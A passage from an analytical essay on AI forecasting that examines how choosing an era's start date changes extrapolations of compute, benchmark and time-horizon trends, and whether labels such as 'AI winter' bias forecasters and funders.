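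There is some evidence for such a gap. Forecasts in the Metaculus tournament were too low for benchmarks and slightly too high for economic measures. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people with excellent records on AI capabilities have done worse on politics, the economy and culture, and that these areas will increasingly determine how AI affects the world. Revenue is evidence against the objection, because customers were paying for AI much sooner than even enthusiasts expected.

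Short-term accuracy doesn't settle who is right about the long term either. In the 2022 tournament, it was almost uncorrelated with views about the risk of catastrophe this century. In the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. One reason is that two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what the scores mean.

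The recent record undermines the reason for pushing back forecasts of human-level AI, though it doesn't justify pulling them forward by any fixed amount. Experts on the panel that underestimated METR's time horizon gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, their median date is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. A sceptic who adds a few decades because they think these experts are hyping AI is correcting for optimism in people whose recent errors on capability were mostly underestimates.

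The first partial test of long-range forecasts comes in 2030. Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Domain experts put it at 9% and superforecasters at 1%.

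## How an era's start date changes a forecast

Forecasters can use an era's start date as a boundary for the data they base their estimates on. Those who reason from how long an era has lasted, or how long researchers have waited for a result, can count the time from that date.

### One slope or two

A forecaster who thinks progress has been steady fits one straight line to the data:

y = a + bt

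Here y is the quantity of interest, such as a test score or the logarithm of computing power, t is time in years, and b is the yearly gain. A forecaster who thinks the pace changed at date T adds a structural break:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T)

The extra term is zero before T, and after T the yearly gain is b + c. Another constant that switches on at T would also allow a sudden jump.

Forecasters can estimate a new era's pace only from data after its start date, and there may be very little of it. With one observation a year, cutting the window from ten years to five makes the estimated slope nearly three times as uncertain. But if the pace changed in the middle of a ten-year window, the estimated slope averages the two rates and may match neither.

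The econometricians Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that the best window can include some data from before the break. Suppose the yearly gain in a score rose to 10 points two years ago, and chance moves each year's gain up or down by about 3 points. The table shows the typical error, in points a year, when a forecaster estimates the current pace by averaging recent gains.

| Years averaged | Pace rose from 8 to 10 | Pace rose from 4 to 10 |
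|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

Including the older data removes more noise than it adds bias if the break was small, but the forecaster should ignore those data if the break was large. The forecaster usually has to judge the size of the break from the same two noisy years of data.

### Three eras of computing power

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published "AI and Compute", which estimated from 15 systems that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. At that rate, it would grow about 200,000-fold in five years.

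Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, examined 123 systems going back to 1952. For roughly the period that OpenAI had studied, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4 months. But the pace did not last. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, whereas OpenAI's trend would have implied an increase of more than 500-fold over those 31 months.

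Sevilla and colleagues divided the history into eras with very different growth rates.

| Era | Dates | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre deep learning | 1952–2010 | about 18 months | 10-fold |
| Deep learning | 2010–2022 | about 6 months | 1,024-fold |
| Large-scale | late 2015–2022 | about 10 months | 64-fold |

The earliest figure is rounded generously. The main regression gives 21.3 months, or sevenfold growth over five years.

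Moving the start of the deep learning era from 2010 to 2012, the year of AlexNet, barely changes the doubling time, which goes from 5.6 to 5.7 months. There was no sudden jump between the two dates, so the move only removes a few systems.

The large-scale era is more doubtful. It overlaps with the deep learning era, because the computation used to train most systems kept doubling every six months after 2015. But a few companies began to train systems, such as AlphaGo, with 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as the existing trend implied. The 10-month doubling time is based on only 16 of these systems. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.7 to 17.1 months, which means growth of between 11-fold and about 220-fold over five years.

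Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged these problems. They first picked out the very large systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. They named 13 systems that could reasonably go on either side of the threshold. They thought the slower growth might be noise, or might reflect the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, limited budgets, or models that companies had kept secret. When they looked only at systems that had set a record for computation, excluding two versions of AlphaGo, growth was about as fast after 2015 as before.

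Later data support that doubt. In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with about three times as many systems, and defined the frontier as the ten largest training runs to date. Growth at the frontier had slowed around 2018, but only to about 4.2-fold a year, rather than the 2.3-fold a year that the 2022 paper had implied. Over five years, those rates compound to about 1,300-fold and 64-fold growth.

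Someone who started from GPT-3 in May 2020 and used the large-scale era's doubling time would have expected the largest model of December 2023 to need about 20 times as much computation. The deep learning era's doubling time of six months would have given a forecast of about 140 times. Google's Gemini Ultra, released that December, used roughly 170 times as much, so the large-scale era, though the newest, gave a much worse forecast.

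The revised figure also depends on a judgment about whether to include the two AlphaGo versions. Keeping them in the data lowers estimated growth since 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. But growth has not since returned to the slower trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for the largest language models since 2020.

### A test for faster progress

Growth in computing power doesn't show how quickly the systems themselves are improving. For that, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from April, tested four measures of capability:

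- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI);
- METR's time horizon, here for tasks that a model completes half the time rather than 80% of the time;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | What it implies |
|---|---|
| One straight line | A constant pace |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and other models | A jump, a new pace, or both |
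| A line with at most one break | A constant pace, or one change at whatever date fits best |
| A line with an added logarithmic term | Very gradual acceleration |
| A quadratic | Steady acceleration |
| A power law | Acceleration that depends on the exponent |
| An exponential | A pace that grows by a constant percentage |
| A hyperbola | An infinite score at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to only the early data, compared its predictions with what happened next, then added one more observation and repeated the test. The researchers decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because companies now release models more often, which can make steady progress look faster.

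There was strong evidence that progress on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics had sped up compared with a single trend line starting in 2023. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit all three measures best. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

WeirdML results showed no acceleration, and one straight line fitted them best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on working under those limits. But the data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

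Several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. This seriously limits long-range forecasts, because a hyperbola and a straight line can agree closely for six months and then differ without limit a few years later.

The winning model also depended on some hindsight. The test's earliest predictions for the ECI used data up to June 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that September, so no forecaster in June could have drawn a separate line for them.

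### When did the pace change?

In a previous analysis of the ECI from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best-fitting date for a break in the trend was 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The name "reasoning models" suggests a later break, in September 2024, but the 90% confidence interval ran from March 2023 to August 2024 and so ended before the first reasoning model. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons put the break in October 2024, with a smaller acceleration of 40%.

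The scores of models without reasoning also suggest that reasoning was not the only cause of the faster progress. In Epoch AI's figures, the best score among these models rose by 3 points a year between March 2023 and June 2024, then by about 11 points a year until February 2025. These rates come from three scores with wide margins of error, but they fit the idea that something else was already speeding up progress. Epoch AI notes that developers made several changes within a few months, including much heavier use of reinforcement learning.

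The cause of the faster pace matters more to a forecast than the exact month it began. If the faster pace came from training models to write out their reasoning, it may fade as that method matures. If it came from a broader change in training, a forecaster who watches only for the end of the reasoning era may be watching the wrong thing.

### Two more years from June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set an ECI record of 162.5. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI noted that a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The table uses that rule to show what three forecasts for June 2028 would mean for the time horizon.

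| Belief | Points a year | ECI in June 2028 | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace of models without reasoning will return | 6 | 174 | 5-fold |
| There has been one era since GPT-4 in March 2023 | 11.2 | 185 | 22-fold |
| A new era began in September 2024 | 14 | 190 | 49-fold |

The seemingly small gap between 174 and 190 becomes an almost tenfold difference in the length of task a model can complete.

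The middle forecast also depends on how one fits the line. The rate of 11.2 points a year is the average rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, calculated from those two models alone. A least-squares line through all 18 record-setting models since GPT-4 rises by about 13.6 points a year, which gives a forecast of 190. Thirteen of the 18 are reasoning models, so they largely determine the slope. With this line, a forecaster who doesn't think a new era began can get nearly the same forecast as one who does.

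Later results show how unreliable a very short window can be. When Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 in almost three months, so a window starting in June would have shown no progress. But in November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which already matched the slowest forecast for 2028.

The trend for reasoning models had implied a score of about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174, so the new score was at the very top of the range. Some of the difference may come from a change in the index, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new statistical method for the ECI from 4 November. But only a very large revision could reconcile the score with the forecast of 6 points a year.

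### Time horizons and the newest data

The time horizon is easier to interpret than the ECI because it is a length of working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its estimates on more than a hundred software tasks.

In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After revising its set of tasks in January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months for the period since 2023. Over two years, the time horizon would grow 11-fold at the slower rate and 48-fold at the faster one. At the same rates, the 80% time horizon would rise from 3.1 hours in spring 2026 to about 33 hours (less than one working week) or about 148 hours (almost four working weeks) in spring 2028.

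Even within one set of scores, the start date changes the estimated doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes in November 2025, according to the METR results that Epoch AI published with its analysis. The time horizon's doubling time up to that point is 6 months when measured from GPT-3 in 2020, 5.6 months from GPT-4 in 2023, and 3.9 months from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. All three figures rely heavily on the score for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20.

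Uncertainty about how long tasks take people has little effect on METR's estimated doubling time, which counts against the objection that the faster pace is an artefact of how researchers measure AI. METR often has only a few human attempts at a task to go by, and it had to estimate the times for some tasks that no human completed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

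If every human time is too short by half, every model's time horizon is also too short by half, and the rate of growth stays the same. An error alters the trend only if it changes with the difficulty of the task. ErnestScribbler identified one possible error of this kind but lacked the data to test it. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger experts, who finished them faster than typical experts would. In that case, the newest models' time horizons would be too short, and true progress would be faster than the trend shows.

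Another problem is that models are becoming too capable for the tests. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it acknowledged that even the new set had relatively few that the latest models could not do. With so few hard tasks left, a handful of them can change a time horizon greatly. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that progress was also getting harder to measure.

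That update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same month, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard it expects of an employee.

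A few weak results show that a model can have a very high ECI and still lack some of the skills researchers need. They don't show that progress on such work is slow, because nobody has comparable scores from 2023. The 2024 break is very probably real for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. There is much less evidence about other work, so a forecaster should be cautious about applying the faster slope to it.

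Another break may already have occurred. METR found that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that AI had probably driven much of the gain by speeding up research, but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

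The ECI gives some independent support. Its record rose by about 13 points a year between September 2024 and October 2025, and by about 18 points a year from then until June 2026. This acceleration is smaller than the one METR found, and both rates depend on choosing October as the dividing line. A forecaster who started a new era there would have only eight months of ECI data to estimate its slope.

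### A clock for success

Some forecasters estimate the chance of human-level AI soon from the length of the wait so far, instead of extrapolating a trend. They usually use the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the eighteenth century.

Suppose that each year has the same unknown chance p of success. Before seeing any evidence, the forecaster treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of n years without success is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a long wait makes high values of p less plausible. Averaging over all the values of p, the chance that the next m years also pass without success is:

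∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

P = m / (n + m + 1)

The forecast for the ten years from 2026 changes with the start date, even when the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. If the count starts at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, n is 70 and the chance of human-level AI is 10/81, or 12%. If it starts with deep learning in 2012, n is 14 and the chance is 40%. If it starts with scaling in 2020, n is 6 and the chance is 59%.

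The rule also makes success implausibly likely when there is no evidence, giving it a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten years. By this reasoning, the organizers of the Dartmouth workshop should have put the chance of human-level AI by 1966 at 91%.

Tom Davidson addressed this in "Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines", a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. Davidson kept the basic method but replaced the 50% chance in the first year with a much smaller one. He compared human-level AI with other ambitious research goals, such as proving famous mathematical conjectures, and settled on about 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the chance in the first year is 1 in k, the formula becomes:

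P = m / (n + m + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where k is 2. The table applies three values of k to the ten years from 2026.

| Clock starts | First-year chance 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 12% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 2012 | 40% | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| 2020 | 59% | 8.7% | 3.2% |

With Davidson's central value, the start date hardly matters, because a forecaster who initially thinks success will probably take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. The start date has a large effect only when the forecaster starts with a high chance of success and lowers it as the years of failure add up.

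But people who start the clock in 2020 usually do so because they think language models made human-level AI much easier to reach, so they would also choose a first-year chance well above 1 in 300. Most of the disagreement is about that chance, and arguing over when the era began can easily hide this.

Davidson mostly used 1956 as the start date. He also considered much earlier dates, but gave distant centuries little weight because hardly anyone was doing relevant work then. His method gave about a 4% chance of human-level AI by 2036 when he measured time in calendar years. His preferred estimate, which also allowed for growth in the number of researchers and in computing power, was about 8%.

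Measuring effort instead of years makes the start date matter less, because so much of the effort is recent. Suppose that research effort has grown by 10% a year since 1956 and will keep growing at that rate. About three-quarters of all the work up to 2026 would then have happened since 2012. Applying Laplace's rule to units of work, each equal to the work done in 1956, gives chances of about 61%, 68% and 79% over the next ten years for the three start dates. Counting years gives 12%, 40% and 59%, so the choice of unit can matter as much as the start date. The chances based on effort are much closer together, but all are higher because the next decade would contain more work than the previous 70 years.

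### A clock for the end of an era

A similar rule estimates when an era will end. In 1969 the astrophysicist Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and wondered how long it would last. He reasoned that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit, so it was equally likely to have come at any point in the wall's lifetime. There was a 50% chance that it had come in the middle half, in which case the wall would stand for between a third of and three times its current age, or another 2.7 to 24 years. The wall came down 20 years later, and Gott published the method in Nature in 1993.

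By the same reasoning, there is an even chance that something is past the middle of its life, so the median estimate of its remaining life equals its present age. The 95% confidence interval for its remaining life runs from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age.

| Era | Age in 2026 | Median end date | 95% range for the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, from 1956 | 70 years | 2096 | 2 to 2,730 years |
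| Deep learning, from 2012 | 14 years | 2040 | 4 months to 546 years |
| Scaling, from 2020 | 6 years | 2032 | 2 months to 234 years |

The method gives a median date of 2032, but its range covers almost every possibility, so quoting the median alone makes the method look far more informative than it is.

Gott's rule gives a chance of m / (n + m) that something of age n will end within m years, which is almost identical to Laplace's formula. With a start date of 2020, Gott's rule gives a 63% chance that the scaling era will end in the next ten years, and Laplace's rule gives a 59% chance of human-level AI in the same period. A later start date raises both probabilities. Both results come from essentially the same calculation, which uses no information about AI except the start date, although people often treat the first as an argument for pessimism and the second as an argument for optimism.

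Both could also be true, because human-level AI might itself end the scaling era, or developers might reach human-level AI after switching to another method.

Gott's rule works best for a visitor who arrives at a random time and knows nothing else. AI forecasters are rarely in that position. People tend to ask whether an era is ending when something has made the question topical, such as the disappointing training runs of late 2024. They also have more useful evidence than the era's age, including chip prices and the growth rate of spending.

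### Choosing the date after seeing the data

All these methods assume that the forecaster did not choose the start date because of what happened around it, but that is almost never true when the date comes from a named era.

Someone who tries many possible break dates in a trend will usually find one that seems to matter. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews calculated how much stronger the evidence has to be to account for this search. In a simple case, the test statistic has to be more than twice as high as for a date chosen in advance.

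In its earlier analysis, Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible break dates between 2021 and 2025. To guard against a chance result, the researchers used criteria that penalize complexity and repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data. On the stricter criterion, a trend with a break beat a single line in about 80% of the resamples. This is fairly good evidence of a break, but it comes from only 17 record scores. The April 2026 test is more convincing because it also checked the curves against later results.

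The problem is harder to fix for clocks. People date eras from successes, such as AlexNet in 2012 and GPT-3 in 2020, rather than from uneventful years. If every success restarts the clock, the forecast probability never has time to fall. A clock that started with reasoning models in 2024 already gives a 77% chance of human-level AI within ten years.

The same rule would have given bad forecasts in the past. When an era is six years old, Laplace's formula gives a 59% chance of human-level AI within the next ten years. It would have given that chance in 1962, six years after Dartmouth, and again in 1986, six years into the expert systems boom. Two failures are too few to show that the figure is wrong now, but the formula gives the same figure whatever the state of the technology.

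A late start can still be reasonable if the argument for it doesn't depend on a famous success. The computers of 1960 were billions of times too slow to train a modern language model, so failure in those years is weak evidence about what is possible today. This supports giving the early years less weight, but it doesn't justify starting in 2012 or 2020 in particular, because computing power grew through the whole period and there is no agreed level at which human-level AI became feasible.

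Forecasters who can't defend one start date can average over several, as Pesaran and Timmermann suggested for estimation windows. With Laplace's rule, weights of 50% on 1956, 30% on 2012 and 20% on 2020 give a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2036. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from 1956 to 2020 raises it to 39%. The choice of dates still affects the forecast, but other people can see by how much and argue about the weights.

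## Whether period labels bias forecasters and funders

A period label biases a forecast if the label changes the forecast while the data stay the same. For example, someone who sees "the reasoning era" printed above a chart may expect faster progress than someone who sees the same chart without those words. This differs from the effect of a start date, which changes a forecast by changing the calculation.

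No published study appears to have tested whether period labels bias people who forecast or fund AI. The closest evidence comes from research on the word "recession" and from experiments in which people judged coloured balls, sales figures and epidemics.

### The word "recession"

By convention, news organizations announce a recession when a country's economy has shrunk for two quarters in a row. After one quarter of decline, a further 0.1% drop usually leads to an announcement while 0.1% growth does not, although the two situations are almost identical.

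*The Economic Impact of Recession Announcements* (Eggers, Ellison and Lee, 2020) used this cut-off to compare similar quarters in 39 countries. Research assistants read newspapers from 14 of those countries. An assistant had about a 63% chance of concluding that the country was definitely in recession when growth was just below zero, against 5% when it was just above zero.

Crossing the line lowered consumer confidence by about one point on an index that usually stands near 100. Growth in consumer spending fell from 0.48% to 0.16% in the same quarter, but that result was only marginally significant and weakened after adjusting for differences between countries. The evidence on business confidence was mixed, and investment did not change that quarter.

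Eggers and colleagues think the word mattered mainly because consumers don't follow growth figures and treat the headline as news. Investors and officials who know AI only from headlines are in a similar position, so the phrase "AI winter" could plausibly affect them. A forecaster who has the benchmark scores has less reason to rely on the phrase. There is also reason for caution because AI winters are mainly about investment, and the study did not find an effect on investment, apart from tentative evidence of one three quarters later.

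Nobody can repeat this study for AI because there is no agreed rule for declaring an AI winter. But even when there is a rule, a label can influence people before anyone knows whether it is right. British newspapers announced a recession in April 2012, and revised figures showed more than a year later that there had been none.

### Reacting to signs of a new era

Anyone trying to decide whether the scaling era has ended is looking for a regime shift, a change in the process that produces the results. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied how well people detect such changes. A computer drew balls from an urn of mostly red balls, and before any draw it might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones. Participants knew the mix in each urn and the chance of a switch.

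Both facts affect how much a blue ball should change someone's mind. Suppose the urns are 60% and 40% red, and the chance of a switch is 2% before each draw. If the first ball is blue, the chance that the switch has happened is:

(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.4) = 3%

If the urns are 90% and 10% red and the chance of a switch is 20%, the same blue ball means a 69% chance.

In Massey and Wu's first experiment, 40 people gave a probability after every ball and earned money for accuracy. They reacted too weakly to blue balls in 11 of the 12 conditions, and most weakly where switches were common and the urns were very different. A second experiment, with 32 students, used sequences for which the correct final probability was almost the same in every condition. The pattern remained, so random error could not fully explain it.

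In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have changed their prediction from red to blue once the blue urn became more likely than not. When switches between urns were rare and the urns were similar, they first predicted blue when the probability of the blue urn averaged only 11%. When switches were common and the urns were very different, they waited until it averaged 90%. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, meaning that people react mainly to the latest signals and too little to how reliable those signals are or how often things change.

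This suggests that people will read too much into a single disappointing AI model, because one model is a noisy signal and the field's main method seldom changes. The reaction to GPT-5 in 2025 looks like an example. But nobody can calculate the correct reaction, because nobody knows how likely a new era is in any given year or what it would look like. AI can also change gradually and more than once, whereas the urn could switch only once.

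The experiments didn't test labels either, and system neglect, the tendency to pay too little attention to how often things change, may even limit one way that labels could cause bias. Seven boundaries in 70 years suggest a 10% chance of a new era each year, while two suggest about 3%. A forecaster prone to system neglect will pay little attention to that difference.

Research on sales forecasting has found a similar pattern using numbers instead of balls. In *Demand forecasting behavior* (2011), Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen modelled how far people adjust a forecast after an error:

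new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest result − old forecast)

α should be 0 if sales only fluctuate by chance around a fixed level, and close to 1 if most changes are permanent. Katok, Hyndman and colleagues repeated the two most extreme conditions with 274 students at two universities (*Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, 2023).

| Condition | Ideal α | Original study | Texas | Michigan |
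|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level with random noise | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Large permanent changes | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Suppose a forecaster expects a score of 60 and a model gets 50 through bad luck. If the forecaster adjusts by 37% of the error (an α of 0.37), the next forecast drops to 56.3, though it should stay at 60. Kremer and colleagues found that such misjudgments reduced accuracy more in stable conditions than in unstable ones, so overreaction did more harm than underreaction.

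This is the best-supported of the laboratory results because it has been replicated. However, the sales series had no built-in upward trend, while most measures of AI have one. When a series is already rising, a forecaster has to judge whether its slope has changed, which is harder than judging whether its level has changed.

### Misjudging exponential growth

Training computation and the time horizons that METR measures have grown roughly exponentially, and people find such growth hard to extrapolate by eye. In a 1963 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Shannon wrote that people extend the past in a straight line while science and technology tend to grow exponentially, so predictions are usually "far too conservative".

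Experiments in the 1970s suggested that people greatly underestimate exponential growth. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), people typically continued a series as if the exponent were less than a fifth of its true value. If METR's time horizons keep growing at their recent pace, someone using a fifth of the true exponent would expect them to grow about twofold in two years instead of 48-fold.

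That figure may be too extreme. *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) argues that the classic experiment behind this research was flawed. But newer studies also find that people underestimate exponential growth. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people, who extended straight lines accurately but consistently underestimated noisy exponential growth.

*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment closest to a test of labels, because it presented the same data in different ways. In April 2020, 122 volunteers saw the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and estimated the number of cases on day 30. Each of the five growth curves appeared on both a linear and a logarithmic scale, with an axis that ended at either 1,000 or 10,000 cases.

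People underestimated growth most when the scale was linear and the axis ran to 10,000, which made the curve look flatter. On a logarithmic scale, the range of the axis made no difference, and estimates for the slowest-growing epidemic were close to correct. But in a later experiment, *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), people underestimated growth on a linear scale and overestimated it on a logarithmic one.

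A chart of AI progress could have the same effect if its axis extended to a distant goal, such as a task that takes a person a year. Stating growth as a doubling time, as METR does, may help. *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) reports that people made smaller errors when growth was stated this way, but its participants were highly educated and already knew about the bias.

These results apply best to people who judge a chart by eye. Forecasters who fit a line to the logarithm of the data avoid most of the problem. Many benchmarks have a maximum score, so scores can't grow exponentially for long, and the tendency to underestimate exponential growth doesn't fully explain why forecasters have recently underestimated AI. That tendency would exist even without period labels, so a study of the labels' effect would have to show everyone the same kind of chart.

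### How institutions use past expectations

Organizations use their forecasts to raise money, recruit people and justify plans. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study the effects of these forecasts, whether or not they come true. In a 2006 review of the field, Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente described how a shared expectation can attract investment and create obligations, because once a funder accepts a promise, it becomes a target the researchers have to meet. DARPA's self-driving vehicle was a target of this kind.

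The review also discusses the idea that people's certainty depends on how close they are to the work. Researchers see the difficulties firsthand, while people one step away, such as managers and investors, are often more confident. The researchers' unease at the 1984 panel, during a commercial boom, fits this idea.

In a 2003 article, Brown and Mike Michael examined how people retell old expectations to support new ones. A scientist might argue for investment by saying that an earlier programme failed because computers were too slow, and that computers are now fast enough. Someone else can use the same failure to argue that the field always disappoints. Both choose a version of the past that suits their argument. Either could be right, so a funder should check the claimed cause of the failure separately.

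In 1982 Patrick Winston, director of MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune that the field was "being whipsawed by our history". Muehlhauser quotes him as saying that when money was scarce, researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Now that AI was fashionable, Winston feared romantic expectations and another great disappointment.

Winston said that a shortage of money made researchers exaggerate, which reverses the usual account that exaggeration leads to a loss of funding. If he was right, a winter could help cause the next boom's inflated promises. But this is one insider's recollection, and he spoke two years before the panel that made the phrase "AI winter" known. His remark is therefore evidence that memories of failure influenced people, but not that the label did.

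Researchers who stopped calling their work "AI" provide better evidence about labels. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* quotes a University of Washington history of computing on how research programmes "had to disguise themselves under different names" to keep their funding. The names included "informatics" and "machine learning". A funder who would reject a proposal under one name but accept it under another is biased by the label.

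But this account is second-hand and gives no examples of such proposals. Arthur Samuel had already used "machine learning" in the title of a 1959 paper about a program that played draughts, so the term wasn't a new euphemism. Some researchers probably chose it because it described their methods better than "AI" did. Funders may also have avoided "AI" because they associated it with hand-written rules, which had often disappointed them. If so, they were using the name as a rough guide to the method, and were unfair mainly to researchers who used other methods.

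Old grant files could help separate these explanations. A historian could take proposals from about 1985 to 1995 that described similar methods, and compare reviews of those that used the term "AI" with reviews of those that didn't.

### Can belief in a winter cause one?

A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's reactions to it make it come true, as when depositors hear that a bank will fail and rush to withdraw their money. A forecast of an AI winter could be self-fulfilling for a laboratory that needs at least six of its ten backers to renew their support. Suppose each backer will renew only if they expect at least five others to do so. The laboratory survives if they all expect the others to renew, but closes if they have all read that a winter is coming and expect the others to leave, even though its technology is the same in both cases.

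This can happen only when backers depend on one another. A start-up that needs new investment every year is much more exposed than a company that pays for research out of its profits. Eggers and colleagues consider a similar explanation for the effect of recession announcements, but think it more likely that people took the headline as information.

A forecast can also be self-defeating. If researchers fear an AI winter and promise less, funders will have less reason to be disappointed, and the winter may never come. The forecaster will then look wrong, even though the warning helped prevent the winter.

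The history of AI gives little support to either idea. The 1984 warning didn't prevent the bust after 1987, though the bust might have been worse without it. It probably didn't cause the bust either, since there was competition from cheaper workstations and federal spending kept rising. Predictions since 2018 of a new winter haven't ended the present boom, so publishing one is evidently not enough to make it come true.

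A historian would need evidence that funders lost confidence before results or revenues gave them a reason to, in order to show that belief caused a winter. Minutes or letters in which funders cited earlier winters would help. Stronger evidence would be that funders who had lived through the 1987 bust cut their support sooner than colleagues considering similar projects. Showing that belief prevented a winter would require evidence that people who heard the warnings made smaller promises and later lost less money than others. Muehlhauser listed how funding responds to hype among the questions left for further research.

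### What labels are good for

Labels can give forecasters useful information. The name "reasoning models", for example, marks a change in how developers train models, and models trained the new way improved faster on most of Epoch AI's measures.

A forecaster who changes a forecast because of a period label may be responding sensibly to facts that the label brings to mind. The forecast is biased only if the forecaster already had those facts and the label still changed it.

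A short name like "the second AI winter" also saves time by referring to several events at once, but people who use it can forget that these events had different causes and happened at different times.

Remembering a failure can also make researchers more careful. Muehlhauser quotes Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, which describes how older researchers realized in the 1970s that their schedule had been far too ambitious. When the field revived in the 1980s, some of them cautioned younger colleagues against overclaiming. Popular Science quotes LeCun making a similar point decades later, that AI had gone through winters "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver".

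The caution that Crevier describes began before the phrase "AI winter" was common, so it came from experience rather than the name. A memorable name may help preserve the lesson after the people who learned it have retired, but it could also make their successors too cautious. Forecasters have mostly underestimated technical progress in recent years, but nobody has shown that stories about past winters were the reason.

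### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would show forecasters the same series of results and change only how the chart divides it. One group would see boundaries with era names, a second would see the same boundaries without names, and a third would see no divisions. Everyone would read the same neutral description of changes in methods and funding, so that the names added no facts. Participants would give a median forecast and an 80% range for one, two and five years ahead.

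An experiment with three groups can separate the effect of a name from the effect of a dividing line. The table shows three possible results, using invented average forecasts of the next year's gain in points.

| No divisions | Dates only | Era names | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | Neither boundaries nor names matter |
| 8 | 11 | 11 | The boundary changes forecasts, and the name adds nothing |
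| 8 | 8 | 11 | The name changes forecasts |

Another group could see a different name for the same years, such as "consolidation" instead of "AI winter". If people who saw the gloomier name made lower forecasts, the wording would be responsible.

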